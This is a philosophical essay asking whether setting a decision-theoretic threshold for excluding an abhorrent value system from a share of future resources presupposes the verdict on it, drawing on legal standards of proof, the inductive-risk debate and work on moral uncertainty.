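# Does setting the threshold for excluding a value system presuppose the verdict on it?

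## What is an exclusion threshold, and what is it made of?

Suppose a body has to divide resources among rival value systems, each a set of aims and standards that its holders want to see realised with a share of those resources. If the body suspects that one system is abhorrent, the exclusion threshold is how confident it must be of that before it shuts the system out. Below the threshold, the system gets its share. The idea comes from the law of evidence, where courts have to decide how sure a jury must be before it convicts.

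The resources here are those of the long-term future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a bargain in which people with common-sense moral views turn the Milky Way into the society they want, while a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, takes every other reachable galaxy. Each group gets something close to the best future it can imagine. Such bargains look attractive when the parties merely want different things, but much worse when one party wants to use its share for something the others regard as an atrocity. People then start to ask for a rule of exclusion.

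The running example is system R, whose holders want to use a small share of future resources to punish wrongdoers forever. They think this is just, and their critics think it is an atrocity.

R is a made-up case, but views like it exist. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the inclusion criteria. It looks for consistent support for eternal punishment, meaning that respondents agreed that if hell did not exist we should create it to punish all evil people forever, chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents met all three conditions. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did. Although these are answers to abstract hypotheticals from unrepresentative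 online samples, and the essay warns that respondents might never act on them, they make it hard to maintain that nobody holds a view like R.

### Two errors and a ratio

An evaluator who has to decide about R can go wrong in two ways. Wrongful exclusion means shutting R out when it is not in fact abhorrent. Wrongful inclusion means giving R its share when it is. (A real arrangement might have options in between, such as admitting R's holders but forbidding some uses of their share. The simple model leaves these out.)

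Let *p* be the evaluator's credence that R is abhorrent, meaning the probability the evaluator gives to that claim. If the evaluator includes R, the decision is a mistake with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* times the cost of wrongful inclusion. If the evaluator excludes R, the decision is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of wrongful exclusion. Exclusion is therefore the cheaper choice, in expectation, when

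$$p \times \text{cost of wrongful inclusion} > (1-p) \times \text{cost of wrongful exclusion}$$

Now write *k* for the cost of wrongful exclusion divided by the cost of wrongful inclusion. Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) and by the cost of wrongful inclusion gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > k, \quad \text{and hence} \quad p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

The right-hand side of the last inequality is the exclusion threshold. The units cancel, so the evaluator only has to say how many times worse one error is than the other, not how bad either is in absolute terms.

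That single number does a lot of work, as three values of *k* show:

| Cost ratio *k* | Threshold | Decision at *p* = 0.05 | Decision at *p* = 0.60 | Decision at *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | include | include | exclude |
| 1 | 0.50 | include | exclude | exclude |
| 1/100 | about 0.01 | exclude | exclude | exclude |

Someone who thinks it ten times worse to silence a decent value system than to fund an abhorrent one will want to be 91% sure that R is abhorrent before excluding it. Someone who thinks that funding endless torture would be a hundred times worse than wrongly silencing R's advocates will exclude R if the chance that it is abhorrent is about 1%. These two people could agree on all the evidence about R, share a credence of 0.60 that it is abhorrent, and still reach opposite decisions. At that credence, an evaluator excludes R if *k* is below 1.5 and includes it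 if *k* is above 1.5.

### The courtroom original

The legal scholar John Kaplan published this calculation in 1968, in an article on how juries and judges find facts. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes on the article, *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, say that under his rule a factfinder should convict when the probability of guilt times the disutility of acquitting a guilty person (*Dg*) exceeds the probability of innocence times the disutility of convicting an innocent one (*Di*). The probability of guilt must therefore exceed 1/(1 + *Dg*/*Di*). This equals *k*/(*k* + 1), with *k* equal to *Di*/*Dg*.

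According to the notes, telling jurors to find the truth is not enough, because jurors who want the truth can still err in two directions and may care more about one error than the other. Criminal and civil courts weigh these errors differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the example of a criminal case in which convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, which sets the threshold at 0.9. In a civil case the two errors may be equally harmful, which lowers the threshold to 0.5.

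A juror does not have to be a utilitarian to use the model. "Utility" here only ranks outcomes and measures how far apart they are. But according to the MIT notes, the model does require numbers for values and comparisons between one person's losses and another's. In the case of R, the people being compared disagree about whether the punishment is a loss.

### Counting the correct decisions too

So far, correct decisions have cost nothing. That is a simplification, since an evaluator may also care how good it is to get things right. There are four possible outcomes: rightful exclusion, wrongful inclusion, rightful inclusion and wrongful exclusion. Write *U* for the utility of each. Exclusion has the higher expected utility when

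$$p\,[U(\text{rightful exclusion}) - U(\text{wrongful inclusion})] > (1-p)\,[U(\text{rightful inclusion}) - U(\text{wrongful exclusion})]$$

Each bracket is the gap between the right decision and the wrong one in the same circumstances. If *k* is redefined as the second gap divided by the first, the threshold is again *k*/(*k* + 1), but "the cost of an error" now means the loss relative to what the correct decision would have achieved.

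Counting the value of correct verdicts can move the threshold considerably. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, describes an example from the legal scholar Erik Lillquist, who gave a true acquittal a utility of 0, a true conviction 1, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10. The false conviction is ten times worse than the false acquittal, so the short formula would give 91%. But the gap between a correct and an incorrect verdict is 10 for an innocent defendant and 2 for a guilty one, so *k* is 5 and the threshold is 83%. Jellema also cites a survey of proposals that all keep the ten-to-one ratio between errors and vary only the value of correct verdicts. Their thresholds range from 55% to 95%.

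Worse, the ten-to-one ratio depends partly on where the scale starts. Subtracting 10 from all four of Lillquist's utilities leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the threshold stays at 83%. But the two errors become −20 and −11, so one is now less than twice as bad as the other. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, compares utility to temperature. We can call one thing twice as hot as another on the Kelvin scale because that scale starts from a real absence of heat, but DeKay thinks the chances of finding an absolute zero for utility are very slim. So anyone who claims that wrongly excluding R would be "ten times worse" than wrongly including it has to say what zero point they are measuring from.

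For some preferences there is no threshold. DeKay notes that if a jury would rather convict even an innocent defendant, the probability of guilt stops mattering. Similarly, an evaluator who wants R's share for other purposes might exclude R even if it were perfectly decent. Another evaluator might think that excluding any value system, however vile, sets off conflicts worse than anything the system would do with its share, and so would include R at every credence.

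The costs might also depend on *p* itself. Wrongly excluding R may seem worse if the evaluator had serious doubts at the time than if the case against R had looked overwhelming. DeKay shows that there is still only one threshold if the costs are linear in *p* and each error is worst where the evidence pointed most strongly against making it. Exclusion can't then be right at one credence, wrong at a somewhat higher one and right again above that. The difference in expected cost between excluding R and not excluding it is quadratic in *p*. Exclusion is clearly worse at *p* = 0 and clearly better at *p* = 1, so the difference crosses zero only once in between.

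### Costs of errors and numbers of errors

Setting *k* = 10 does not mean that ten abhorrent systems will be admitted for every decent one shut out. Lawyers have often read William Blackstone's maxim, that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer, as a ratio of outcomes, and have inferred that jurors should convict only when they are 91% sure. DeKay's main point is that this inference fails, because a 91% threshold can produce any ratio of errors, including one with more innocent people convicted than guilty people acquitted. The ratio depends on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and on how many defendants are guilty.

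The same threshold and the same weighting of errors can produce very different ratios of wrongful exclusions to wrongful inclusions, depending on the evaluator's credences that the systems under review are abhorrent. Suppose an evaluator reviews 1,000 value systems with a threshold of 0.91, and the credences are accurate, so that 95% of the systems assigned a credence of 0.95 really are abhorrent. If 900 systems are assigned 0.95 and 100 are assigned 0.05, the evaluator excludes the 900, of which 45 are decent, and admits the 100, of which 5 are abhorrent. That is nine wrongful exclusions for each wrongful inclusion, even though the evaluator regards wrongful exclusion as ten times worse. If instead 100 systems are assigned 0.95 and 900 are assigned 0.50, the evaluator makes 5 wrongful exclusions and 450 wrongful inclusions, a ratio of one to ninety.

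The two ratios measure different things, then, and nobody can find *k* by asking how many abhorrent systems we should tolerate per decent one excluded. The threshold also isn't chosen to minimize the number of errors. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the threshold with the fewest expected errors is always 0.5. An evaluator who picks a different one accepts more errors in total to make fewer of the worse kind.

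### Three ways for a starting point to be neutral

If *k* has to come from judgments about how bad each error is, it matters a great deal whose judgments they are. Jellema describes a study of physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals, in which former patients and psychiatrists compared two errors: restraining a patient who did not need it, and failing to restrain one who did. For the median former patient, one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain. For the median doctor, one failure to restrain was as bad as seven needless restraints. By the short formula, the patients' answer means restraining someone only when at least 99.3% sure that it is necessary, while the doctors' answer sets that threshold at 12.5%.

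Jellema concludes that there is no social consensus on how bad such harms are. Laudan and Saunders (2009), in *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, report significant disagreement even among legal scholars about how desirable the different trial outcomes are, though they hope to narrow it. Patients and doctors in the restraints study could presumably agree on what a needless restraint is, but R's holders and critics have less common ground than that.

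An obvious response is to look for a neutral starting point, which would be a cost ratio, or a way of finding one, that favours neither side's values. But "neutral" can mean several things here, and a starting point can be neutral in one sense and not in another.

A ratio is neutral in source if it is chosen without using either side's scale of good and bad. Choosing *k* at random would qualify, but the result might be 1/100, and R's holders would have good reason to object.

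A ratio is neutral in acceptability if both sides could accept it, wherever it came from, even from the critics. R's holders could agree to a low threshold because they want protection from value systems they find abhorrent.

Neutrality in effect requires that the ratio, once in use, not favour either side. This is a separate requirement because a ratio chosen without bias can still settle the case. At a credence of 0.60, a ratio of 1 excludes R, while a ratio of 2, which puts the threshold at 0.67, lets it in, and the hat could have produced either ratio. Both sides may also accept a ratio that they know favours one of them, if the alternative is no agreement.

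### The charge of circularity

The objection is that no value of *k* for R can be neutral in the way the rule needs. The threshold for excluding R depends on *k*, and to set *k* the evaluator has to compare how much would be lost by funding endless punishment if it is an atrocity with how much would be lost by preventing it if it is just. But the value of endless punishment is exactly what R's holders and critics disagree about. Critics who weigh the two errors by their own values get a threshold so low that R is almost certain to fail, and holders who do the same get one so high that R is almost certain to pass. Either way, according to the objection, the evaluator has taken a side on R before weighing any of the evidence about it.

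## Why can evidence alone not set the threshold?

If the evidence about R also determined how much evidence is enough, nobody would need *k*, and the charge of circularity would have no basis. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1940s whether evidence can do this, in their work on inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Their cases mostly involve drugs, vaccines and chemicals, but the problem has the same structure.

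### Rudner's argument

The usual starting point is *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953). Rudner wanted an argument that values enter science that would hold even for a perfect scientist. He was unhappy with the standard reasons, which were that people have to decide to have a science at all, that scientists choose their problems, and that scientists are human and have biases. A defender of value-free science can grant all of this and reply that none of it belongs to scientific method.

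Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. To do this they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to warrant acceptance.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

Step 2 relies on the fact that evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so someone must always decide whether the evidence is strong enough. For step 3, Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. We would want to be much surer of the first, because people may die if it is wrong.

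Suppose that wrongly passing the drug is 99 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, while wrongly shipping the buckles is three times as bad as wrongly scrapping them. The threshold formula then gives 99% for the drug and 75% for the buckles. If each hypothesis has a probability of 90% after testing, the manufacturer should ship the buckles and withhold the drug, although the evidence is equally strong in both cases.

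Rudner thinks the point is general. A statistician testing a hypothesis has to choose a significance level, roughly the rate of false alarms they will accept. Rudner cites a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels. He also says it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project scientists wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they did not insist on being surer.

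He credited C. West Churchman, Russell Ackoff and Abraham Wald with earlier versions of the argument. According to Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, Churchman had proposed in 1948 that every scientific hypothesis is a possible course of action towards some end. In his famous 1965 discussion of inductive risk, Carl Hempel argued that values have no bearing on how well the evidence confirms a hypothesis, but that a rule for accepting hypotheses depends on the values someone assigns to the possible outcomes. In the terms used for R, evidence bears on *p* but cannot set the threshold.

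### Could the scientist just report a probability?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, disputed step 1. He agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments, and concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine. A test on a sample makes it probable, to some definite degree, that the batch is free from active virus. Jeffrey argues that we can't tell whether that probability is high enough to accept the hypothesis until we know what the vaccine is for. It might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too low for inoculating children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify the use. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will therefore serve either the physician or the veterinarian badly. Using the strictest standard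 anyone might need doesn't help, since it would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. But if the scientist gives both of them the same probability, each can decide by how serious each possible mistake would be in their own case.

Rudner had anticipated this. To determine that a hypothesis has probability *p*, he wrote, is to accept another hypothesis, that its probability is *p*. That acceptance needs a threshold too. Jeffrey denied this, saying that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than accepting any others. He listed Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view and allowed that these difficulties might be fatal to it, but said that they could not make it tenable to hold that scientists accept hypotheses.

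Heather Douglas, who revived the debate around 2000, sided with Rudner. In her view, scientists who do not accept the statement that the probability is *p* need a probability for that statement, then a probability for the new one, and so on. Schurz, in *Hypothetical value judgements*, answers that the regress stops almost at once. Suppose a scientist is 95% sure that the risk of error lies between 4% and 6%. Someone who has to act can use the expected value, 5%, or can check the decision at both limits, though this sometimes won't settle it. A third layer of probabilities would make no practical difference. Henschen (2021) had already argued that in ordinary statistical testing the chain of probabilities ends in checks on the design of the experiment.

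On this point Jeffrey's side looks right, at least for decisions that compare expected costs. An evaluator who is torn evenly between a credence of 0.50 and one of 0.70 that R is abhorrent should choose exactly as if the credence were 0.60. With fixed costs, expected cost is linear in *p*, so only the average matters. (Moral uncertainty may produce a different regress, about how to weigh moral theories, and this answer does not reach it.)

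Douglas also replies, without relying on the regress, that scientists face inductive risks long before they have a final probability to report. In her example, researchers feed dioxin to laboratory rats and look for cancer, and a pathologist has to decide whether borderline tissue samples are cancerous. Calling them all cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous, and calling them all harmless makes it look safer. Douglas therefore holds in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values cannot be completely excluded even when scientists justify their claims. Schurz thinks the pathologist should mark the borderline samples and leave them out of the calculation, and that any remaining risks add up to one overall risk, which the scientist can report. That is a good rule where people can estimate the risks. Schurz admits that some risks may be unknown or only shakily estimated, and says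 that scientists should then be open about this.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. These advisers have to put their findings into a form that policy makers can use, and she argues that for practical reasons they cannot do this without making value judgments.

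### Believing and acting

Isaac Levi objected to both Rudner and Jeffrey. He thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, and that retreating to probabilities was an overreaction. But he held that accepting a hypothesis means deciding what to believe, which differs from deciding what to do. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, Levi describes the position he opposes as reducing accepting a proposition to acting on it relative to some objective. If the two are distinct, the consequences of acting on a false hypothesis need not determine when a scientist may believe it. Levi agrees that scientists need minimum probabilities for acceptance, but denies that these have to come from the values of the investigator or the investigator's clients.

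Audi applies this to Rudner's drug. A scientist might accept that the drug is not toxic but refuse to support its general use until they have tested it further, and might still take it in a life-or-death emergency. This is consistent because whether the hypothesis is scientifically acceptable is a different question from whether a particular action is reasonable given how probable the hypothesis is. Audi thinks Rudner conflated the two. He grants that adopting a standard for acceptance involves evaluation, but says Rudner did not show that the evaluation has to be moral.

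### Leaving the price to the user

Scientists who report uncertainty instead of verdicts have to make their reports usable. Gregor Betz proposed in 2013 that they hedge by qualifying a claim or stating its uncertainty until they no longer need a value judgment to assert it. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, connects this proposal with a worry about autonomy. People rely on science to make their own choices, and scientists who build moral assumptions into their findings restrict those choices without anyone's consent.

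A bare probability may mean little to a layperson, so Schurz wants scientists to also say what it would imply for someone with given values. He calls this a hypothetical value judgment. Suppose seismologists put the chance of a strong earthquake at 5%. Staying at home does no harm if there is no earthquake and great harm if there is one, while evacuating does the same moderate harm either way. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the seismologists can say that evacuating is better for anyone who thinks being at home in an earthquake would be more than 20 times as bad as evacuating, without saying how bad either is.

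Schurz uses a real case, the earthquake of April 2009 in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed more than 300 people. In 2012 a court sentenced six earthquake experts and a government official to prison for having given the all-clear. The experts replied that they had only called the tremors normal, and in 2014 they won their appeal, while the official's conviction stood. Schurz concludes that an expert who announces an all-clear makes a decision that belongs to the residents. If the risk rises from 0.5% to 1%, a mother with children may reasonably leave, and a farmer with livestock may reasonably stay. By his rule, residents should leave at a 0.5% risk if they judge the harm from an earthquake to be more than 200 times the burden of evacuating. At 1%, the break-even point falls to 100 times, so anyone who puts the harm at 150 times the burden should now leave.

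An adviser on R could use the same method. With a credence of 0.60 that R is abhorrent, the adviser would recommend excluding R to anyone who regards wrongful inclusion as more than two-thirds as bad as wrongful exclusion, and including it otherwise. This advice is honest, and people on both sides could accept it as a conditional. The residents of L'Aquila could each act on their own ratio, and Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian could each do what suited their patients. But a body dividing up future resources has to make one decision about R that applies to both its critics and its holders, so it has to use a single ratio.

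### Two claims inside the argument

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, split the argument from inductive risk into two theses and reject both. The first, epistemic insufficiency, is that no purely epistemic basis (one concerned only with knowledge and truth) can set a threshold for all scientific claims. The second, legitimate value-encroachment, is that social values may properly set it instead. Someone could accept the first and still deny the second.

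They argue against epistemic insufficiency that scientific thresholds are less arbitrary than they look. Particle physicists demand far lower rates of false alarms than psychologists do, but the two fields also differ in their typical sample sizes and in how many of the hypotheses they test are likely to be true. Researchers who dispute a threshold argue about factors like these. Nobody can show that 0.05 is right and 0.05001 wrong, but moral values could not justify so fine a line either, and the same problem arises for any vague boundary, such as the number of grains that make a heap. Scientists want a good balance between making discoveries and avoiding false ones.

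This is a strong reply on behalf of science, but it doesn't quite show that evidence alone sets the threshold. Somebody who balances missed discoveries against false ones is still comparing how bad two errors are, even if only for knowledge. Dressel illustrates this with an idealised scientist who maximises expected utility and is deciding whether to use a method, such as a climate model. The threshold has the same four-outcome form as the one for R, but the outcomes are now truth, error, missed truth and averted error. Dressel then gives scientific utilities a weight of *T* and all other utilities a weight of 1 − *T*. At *T* = 1 the scientist cares only about science and still gets a threshold. Dressel concludes that Rudner was wrong if he meant that a perfect scientist *must* use moral values. But Dressel thinks the scientist *should* use them when a choice is uncertain, unavoidable and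 momentous for things outside science that matter ethically.

A decision about R meets all three conditions, and setting *T* = 1 would make little sense for it. That would mean weighing the two errors by how much each would hold back scientific knowledge, which is not what R's holders and critics are arguing about. The evaluator also cannot defer judgment until more evidence arrives, which is the usual remedy for scientific disagreement according to Uygun Tunç and Tunç, because R either has the use of its share or does not while the decision is pending.

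Uygun Tunç and Tunç's case against legitimate value-encroachment is closer to the trouble with R. If social values may move a threshold, something has to limit how far, or people can raise the standard until no evidence meets it or lower it until almost any evidence does. They mention an experiment whose researchers deliberately let their rate of false positives rise and found evidence that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger. If the limit is epistemic, values no longer control the threshold. If the limit consists of the "right" values, someone has to decide which values those are, using standards that themselves belong to some system of values. Even avoiding harm, which sounds uncontroversial, matters more to liberals than to conservatives.

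They offer this as a reason to keep social values out of scientific inference, but not out of policy. They distinguish the threshold that best controls error in research from the level of evidence that justifies a particular action given a particular social aim, and they leave the latter to people who have to weigh what is at stake.

### Direct and indirect roles

Douglas also saw the danger of letting values decide what scientists conclude, and tried to limit it by distinguishing two roles for values. A value plays a direct role when it is a reason for accepting a claim, and an indirect role when it only helps settle how much evidence the claim needs. If a toxicologist declares a pesticide safe because she wants farmers to have it, her values play a direct role. If she asks for extra tests because people would get cancer if she wrongly declared it safe, her values play an indirect role.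 Douglas permits the indirect role throughout science but, with rare exceptions, wants to exclude the direct role from judgments about data and theories.

Elliott finds that the line between direct and indirect roles for values is harder to draw than it looks, because Douglas and her predecessors seem to draw it in different places. In Hempel's logical version, values are not evidence for a factual hypothesis but do bear on the rules for accepting it. This version is the clearest, and Elliott thinks it could form part of an ideal for science. Another version contrasts believing a theory with accepting it as a basis for action, but whether those attitudes are really distinct is disputed. Douglas herself mostly contrasts the results a scientist hopes to bring about by accepting a claim (the direct role) with the results of being mistaken (the indirect role).

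Elliott asks why a scientist deciding how to act should count the harm done by errors but not the good done by correct decisions. A full cost-benefit analysis would include both, which would make Douglas's distinction irrelevant. The threshold for R supports his point, because in the four-outcome formula it depends on the value of rightful exclusion as well as the harm of wrongful inclusion. A critic who strongly wants R excluded, and so places a high value on rightful exclusion, lowers the threshold without changing the evidence. Under Douglas's distinction, that value seems to play a direct role, since the critic is counting a result they hope to achieve, yet it affects the decision only by changing how much evidence is required.

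It would also be hard to enforce. Elliott doubts that scientists can tell by introspection whether they have raised the standard of proof, interpreted the evidence favourably, or treated a welcome conclusion as likely. R's critics and holders would presumably find this no easier. Both versions that contrast evidence with standards were also designed for factual hypotheses, whereas "R is abhorrent" is a claim about value.

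### What carries over to exclusion

Philosophers still disagree about whether Rudner was right about science, but a rule for excluding value systems does not depend on settling that dispute. Excluding R is an act, and Jeffrey never denied that acts depend on utilities. He wanted scientists to report probabilities so that the people acting could supply the utilities. Similarly, on Levi's distinction, a panel of moral philosophers could come to believe that R is abhorrent without considering the consequences of exclusion, but somebody would still have to decide whether the belief is secure enough to act on. Betz's hedges and Schurz's conditionals improve what the panel tells the decision-makers. In each case, the adviser can leave the judgment of how bad each of the two errors would be to the decision-maker, who cannot leave it to anyone else.

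If a body excludes R at a credence of 0.60, it has acted as though *k* were at most 1.5, even if it never discussed *k* or refused to state a value for it. One reason to state *k* openly is Rudner's warning that scientists who ignore their value decisions will still make them, only "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly".

Rudner's argument doesn't help in choosing *k*, because it works equally well for someone who thinks wrongful exclusion ten times worse than wrongful inclusion and for someone who thinks it a hundred times less bad. His drug example seems to yield an answer because he can say that a mistake would be grave "by our moral standards", and nobody he is addressing thinks that poisoning patients might be a good thing. R's holders think that endless punishment is a good thing, so there are no such shared standards in their case. Rudner recognized that his argument left the values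 themselves to be worked out. He called for a science of ethics to determine which value decisions people ought to make, and expected that it would probably not be well under way for many generations.

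## Does pricing the errors presuppose the verdict?

The charge of circularity against a threshold for R can be put in five steps:

1. The body may exclude R only if its credence that R is abhorrent is above *k*/(*k* + 1).
2. To find *k*, it has to say how bad it would be to include R wrongly and how bad it would be to exclude R wrongly.
3. It cannot say either without first deciding whether endless punishment is an atrocity.
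4. Deciding that endless punishment is an atrocity amounts to deciding that R is abhorrent.
5. So the body must reach its verdict on R before it can work out how sure of that verdict it needs to be.

The best reply rejects step 3. To say how bad wrongful inclusion would be, an evaluator has to judge how bad it would be to give R a share if R is abhorrent, and she can do that while thinking that R is probably fine. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of an asteroid with a 1-in-1,000 chance of wiping out humanity in 20 years, and a million-dollar device that would deflect it. Obviously we should build the device. In working this out, we count the loss of humanity at its full size without assuming that the asteroid will hit, because the probability enters separately. In the rule for R, the evaluator's opinion about whether R is abhorrent goes into *p*, and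 *k* only compares what would be lost on each supposition.

### Why the rule is not strictly circular

The evaluator's argument is not circular on the traditional definition, which counts an argument as circular if its conclusion is one of its premises. The premises are a credence, two conditional costs and a preference for the lower expected cost, and they don't include "R is abhorrent". But this definition misses some circular arguments. Sgaravatti (2013), in *Petitio Principii*, points out that someone who wants to argue "A, therefore A" can pick an unrelated claim B and argue "A or B; A or not-B; therefore A", which is just as circular even though A is no longer a premise.

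Sgaravatti proposes that an argument is circular, relative to a body of evidence, if a person with that evidence cannot have a justified belief in the premises without having one in the conclusion. The threshold rule passes this test too. An evaluator with a credence of 0.30 that R is abhorrent has no justified belief that it is, but may have a justified belief that funding R, if it is abhorrent, would be ten times as bad as wrongly excluding it. Nor does that ratio presuppose that R should be excluded. It sets *k* at 0.1 and the threshold at about 9%, so an evaluator whose credence was 0.05 would use the same ratio and let R in.

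In *Question-Begging Arguments as Ones That Do Not Extend Knowledge*, Ebert counts a valid argument as question-begging if it could not possibly help a minimally competent knower to learn anything. The rule also seems to pass this test, because someone can know *p* and how bad each error would be without yet having worked out which decision has the lower expected loss.

Particular evaluators can still argue in a circle, because on Sgaravatti's account circularity depends on the evidence a person has. His example is the argument that God exists because the Bible says so and everything in the Bible is true. This is circular for people whose only grounds for trusting the Bible are that God exists, but not for people with independent grounds. Similarly, a critic of R might claim that wrongly including it would be a very serious error. If the critic's only reason is that R is obviously vile, the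 claim rests on the verdict. If the critic cites how many people R would punish and how much pain they would feel, the argument is not strictly circular, because someone undecided about R could accept those grounds.

### The scale is still in dispute

Supposing that R is abhorrent settles that including it would be bad, but not how bad. Imagine that a panel has put the probability that R is abhorrent at 0.30, and that R's critics and holders both accept this figure for the purposes of the decision. Each side then prices the two errors, honestly making the supposition that each price requires:

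| | Critics | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrongful inclusion | 100 | 10 |
| Cost of wrongful exclusion | 10 | 100 |
| Cost ratio *k* | 0.1 | 10 |
| Exclusion threshold | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Expected cost of including R | 30 | 3 |
| Expected cost of excluding R | 7 | 70 |
| Decision | exclude | include |

Critics and holders of R disagree about how bad each error would be, but neither side has assumed that it is right about R. The critics think that if R is abhorrent, including it would make its victims suffer pointlessly forever, and that if it isn't, excluding it would only leave some deserved punishment undone. The holders think that if they are wrong, including R would waste a small share of resources on people who had little claim to better treatment, and that if they are right, excluding it would let the worst wrongdoers escape justice forever.

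In odds form, the rule is *p*/(1 − *p*) > *k*. Only the comparison between the odds and *k* affects the decision, so cutting *k* tenfold has the same effect as raising the odds tenfold. At a credence of 0.30, the odds that R is abhorrent are 3 to 7, or about 0.43. We can compare critics and holders by converting their positions to a ratio of 1, which serves only as a common unit. Critics with a ratio of 0.1 decide as if they had that common ratio and were 81% sure that R is abhorrent, while holders with a ratio of 10 decide as if they were 4% sure. A critic who cannot persuade people that R is probably abhorrent can get the same result by persuading them to accept a lower *k*.

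On Frank Jackson's account, which Sgaravatti discusses, an argument begs the question if any sane person who doubted its conclusion would have background beliefs relative to which the evidence for its premises would be no evidence. Such an argument could not convince doubters. The critics support their ratio of 0.1 by pointing to the suffering R would cause. But R's holders think suffering is no loss when wrongdoers deserve it. Even supposing that R is abhorrent, they may think the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in the waste. The critics' argument therefore gives them no reason to accept the ratio. It may still persuade an undecided onlooker who has no settled view about deserved suffering, so it begs the question against R's holders but not against everyone who doubts that R is abhorrent.

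Loaded words can have the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of arguing that capital punishment is wrong because it requires murdering human beings. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether an execution is murder. Similarly, a critic who says that including R would mean "funding torture" uses a word that R's holders would dispute.

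The question the evaluator is answering also matters. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, distinguishes how much value a moral theory assigns to an option from how much the evaluator would desire the option, supposing the theory were true. In his example, a lottery winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory that assigns a value of 1,000 to giving the money to a malaria charity and 10 to giving it to family. The winner has a credence of 0.6 in another theory, which assigns 40 to the charity and 60 to family. Using the theories' own values, the charity has an expected value of 424 and the family 40. The charity would come out ahead at any credence in the impartial theory above about 2%, because it leads by 990 on that theory and trails by only 20 on the other.

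Makins prefers to ask about desires. Suppose the winner would prefer the charity if the impartial theory were true, but only as strongly as they would prefer their family if the family-centred theory were true. The money then goes to the family, because the winner thinks the family-centred theory is more likely.

Asking about desires has the advantage that everyone can produce an answer. For R, however, it openly makes the price depend on how much the evaluator cares. Makins holds that rationality, in the sense of choosing good means to one's ends, doesn't require any particular degree of moral commitment. R's holders could then suppose that R is abhorrent, find that they would hardly mind, and make no mistake in reasoning. Asking what the theories say avoids this, but "R is abhorrent" is not a single theory, and the theories that imply it give different reasons and different amounts. (Whether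 amounts from different theories can be compared at all is a further difficulty.)

### Pricing what one thinks impossible

R's holders might object that they can't say how bad it would be to include R wrongly. Philosophers usually think that basic moral truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise. If endless punishment is just, then it is just in every possible situation, and "if our values are abhorrent" describes none of them. On a common view of counterfactuals, any claim about what would happen if something impossible were the case is trivially true. It would then be true both that including R would be a catastrophe and that it would be harmless. R's critics face the same problem when asked what would be lost by excluding R if endless torture were just.

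The usual answer is that the possibility is epistemic, meaning that for all the evaluator knows, R is abhorrent. Sepielli agrees that several interpretations of probability leave no room for a 35% chance that a basic moral claim is true. He thinks the relevant probabilities are those we use to express our confidence in a claim, rather than to report our state of mind, and he sees no reason in principle why moral claims cannot have them. One of his examples is whether you ought to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. One reason to think not is the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen. Learning that this doctrine is false should make us more confident that pushing is right, but not certain, since there may be other objections to pushing.

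We also estimate how bad possibilities of this kind would be outside ethics. A bank may need a very large prime number for a code. The number it has picked is either necessarily prime or necessarily not, but before it finishes checking, the bank can still say how much it would lose if the number turned out not to be prime.

R's holders might reply that they cannot even imagine their values being abhorrent. Joshua May has argued that our difficulty in imagining a world where, say, torturing babies is justified supports the view that basic moral truths are necessary. Licon (2020), in *Skeptical Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, answers that readers would also balk at a story whose author announced that rotting garbage was beautiful, yet few would infer that its ugliness is a necessary truth. Licon adds that evolution might have given us the same moral intuitions whether or not there were any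 moral facts. If so, being unable to imagine that one is wrong is poor evidence that one is right, for R's critics as much as for its holders. Insisting that they are certain doesn't help the holders either. Sepielli argues that what matters is how reasonable someone's confidence is, since nobody would excuse a Nazi's crimes because he was very sure of his moral views.

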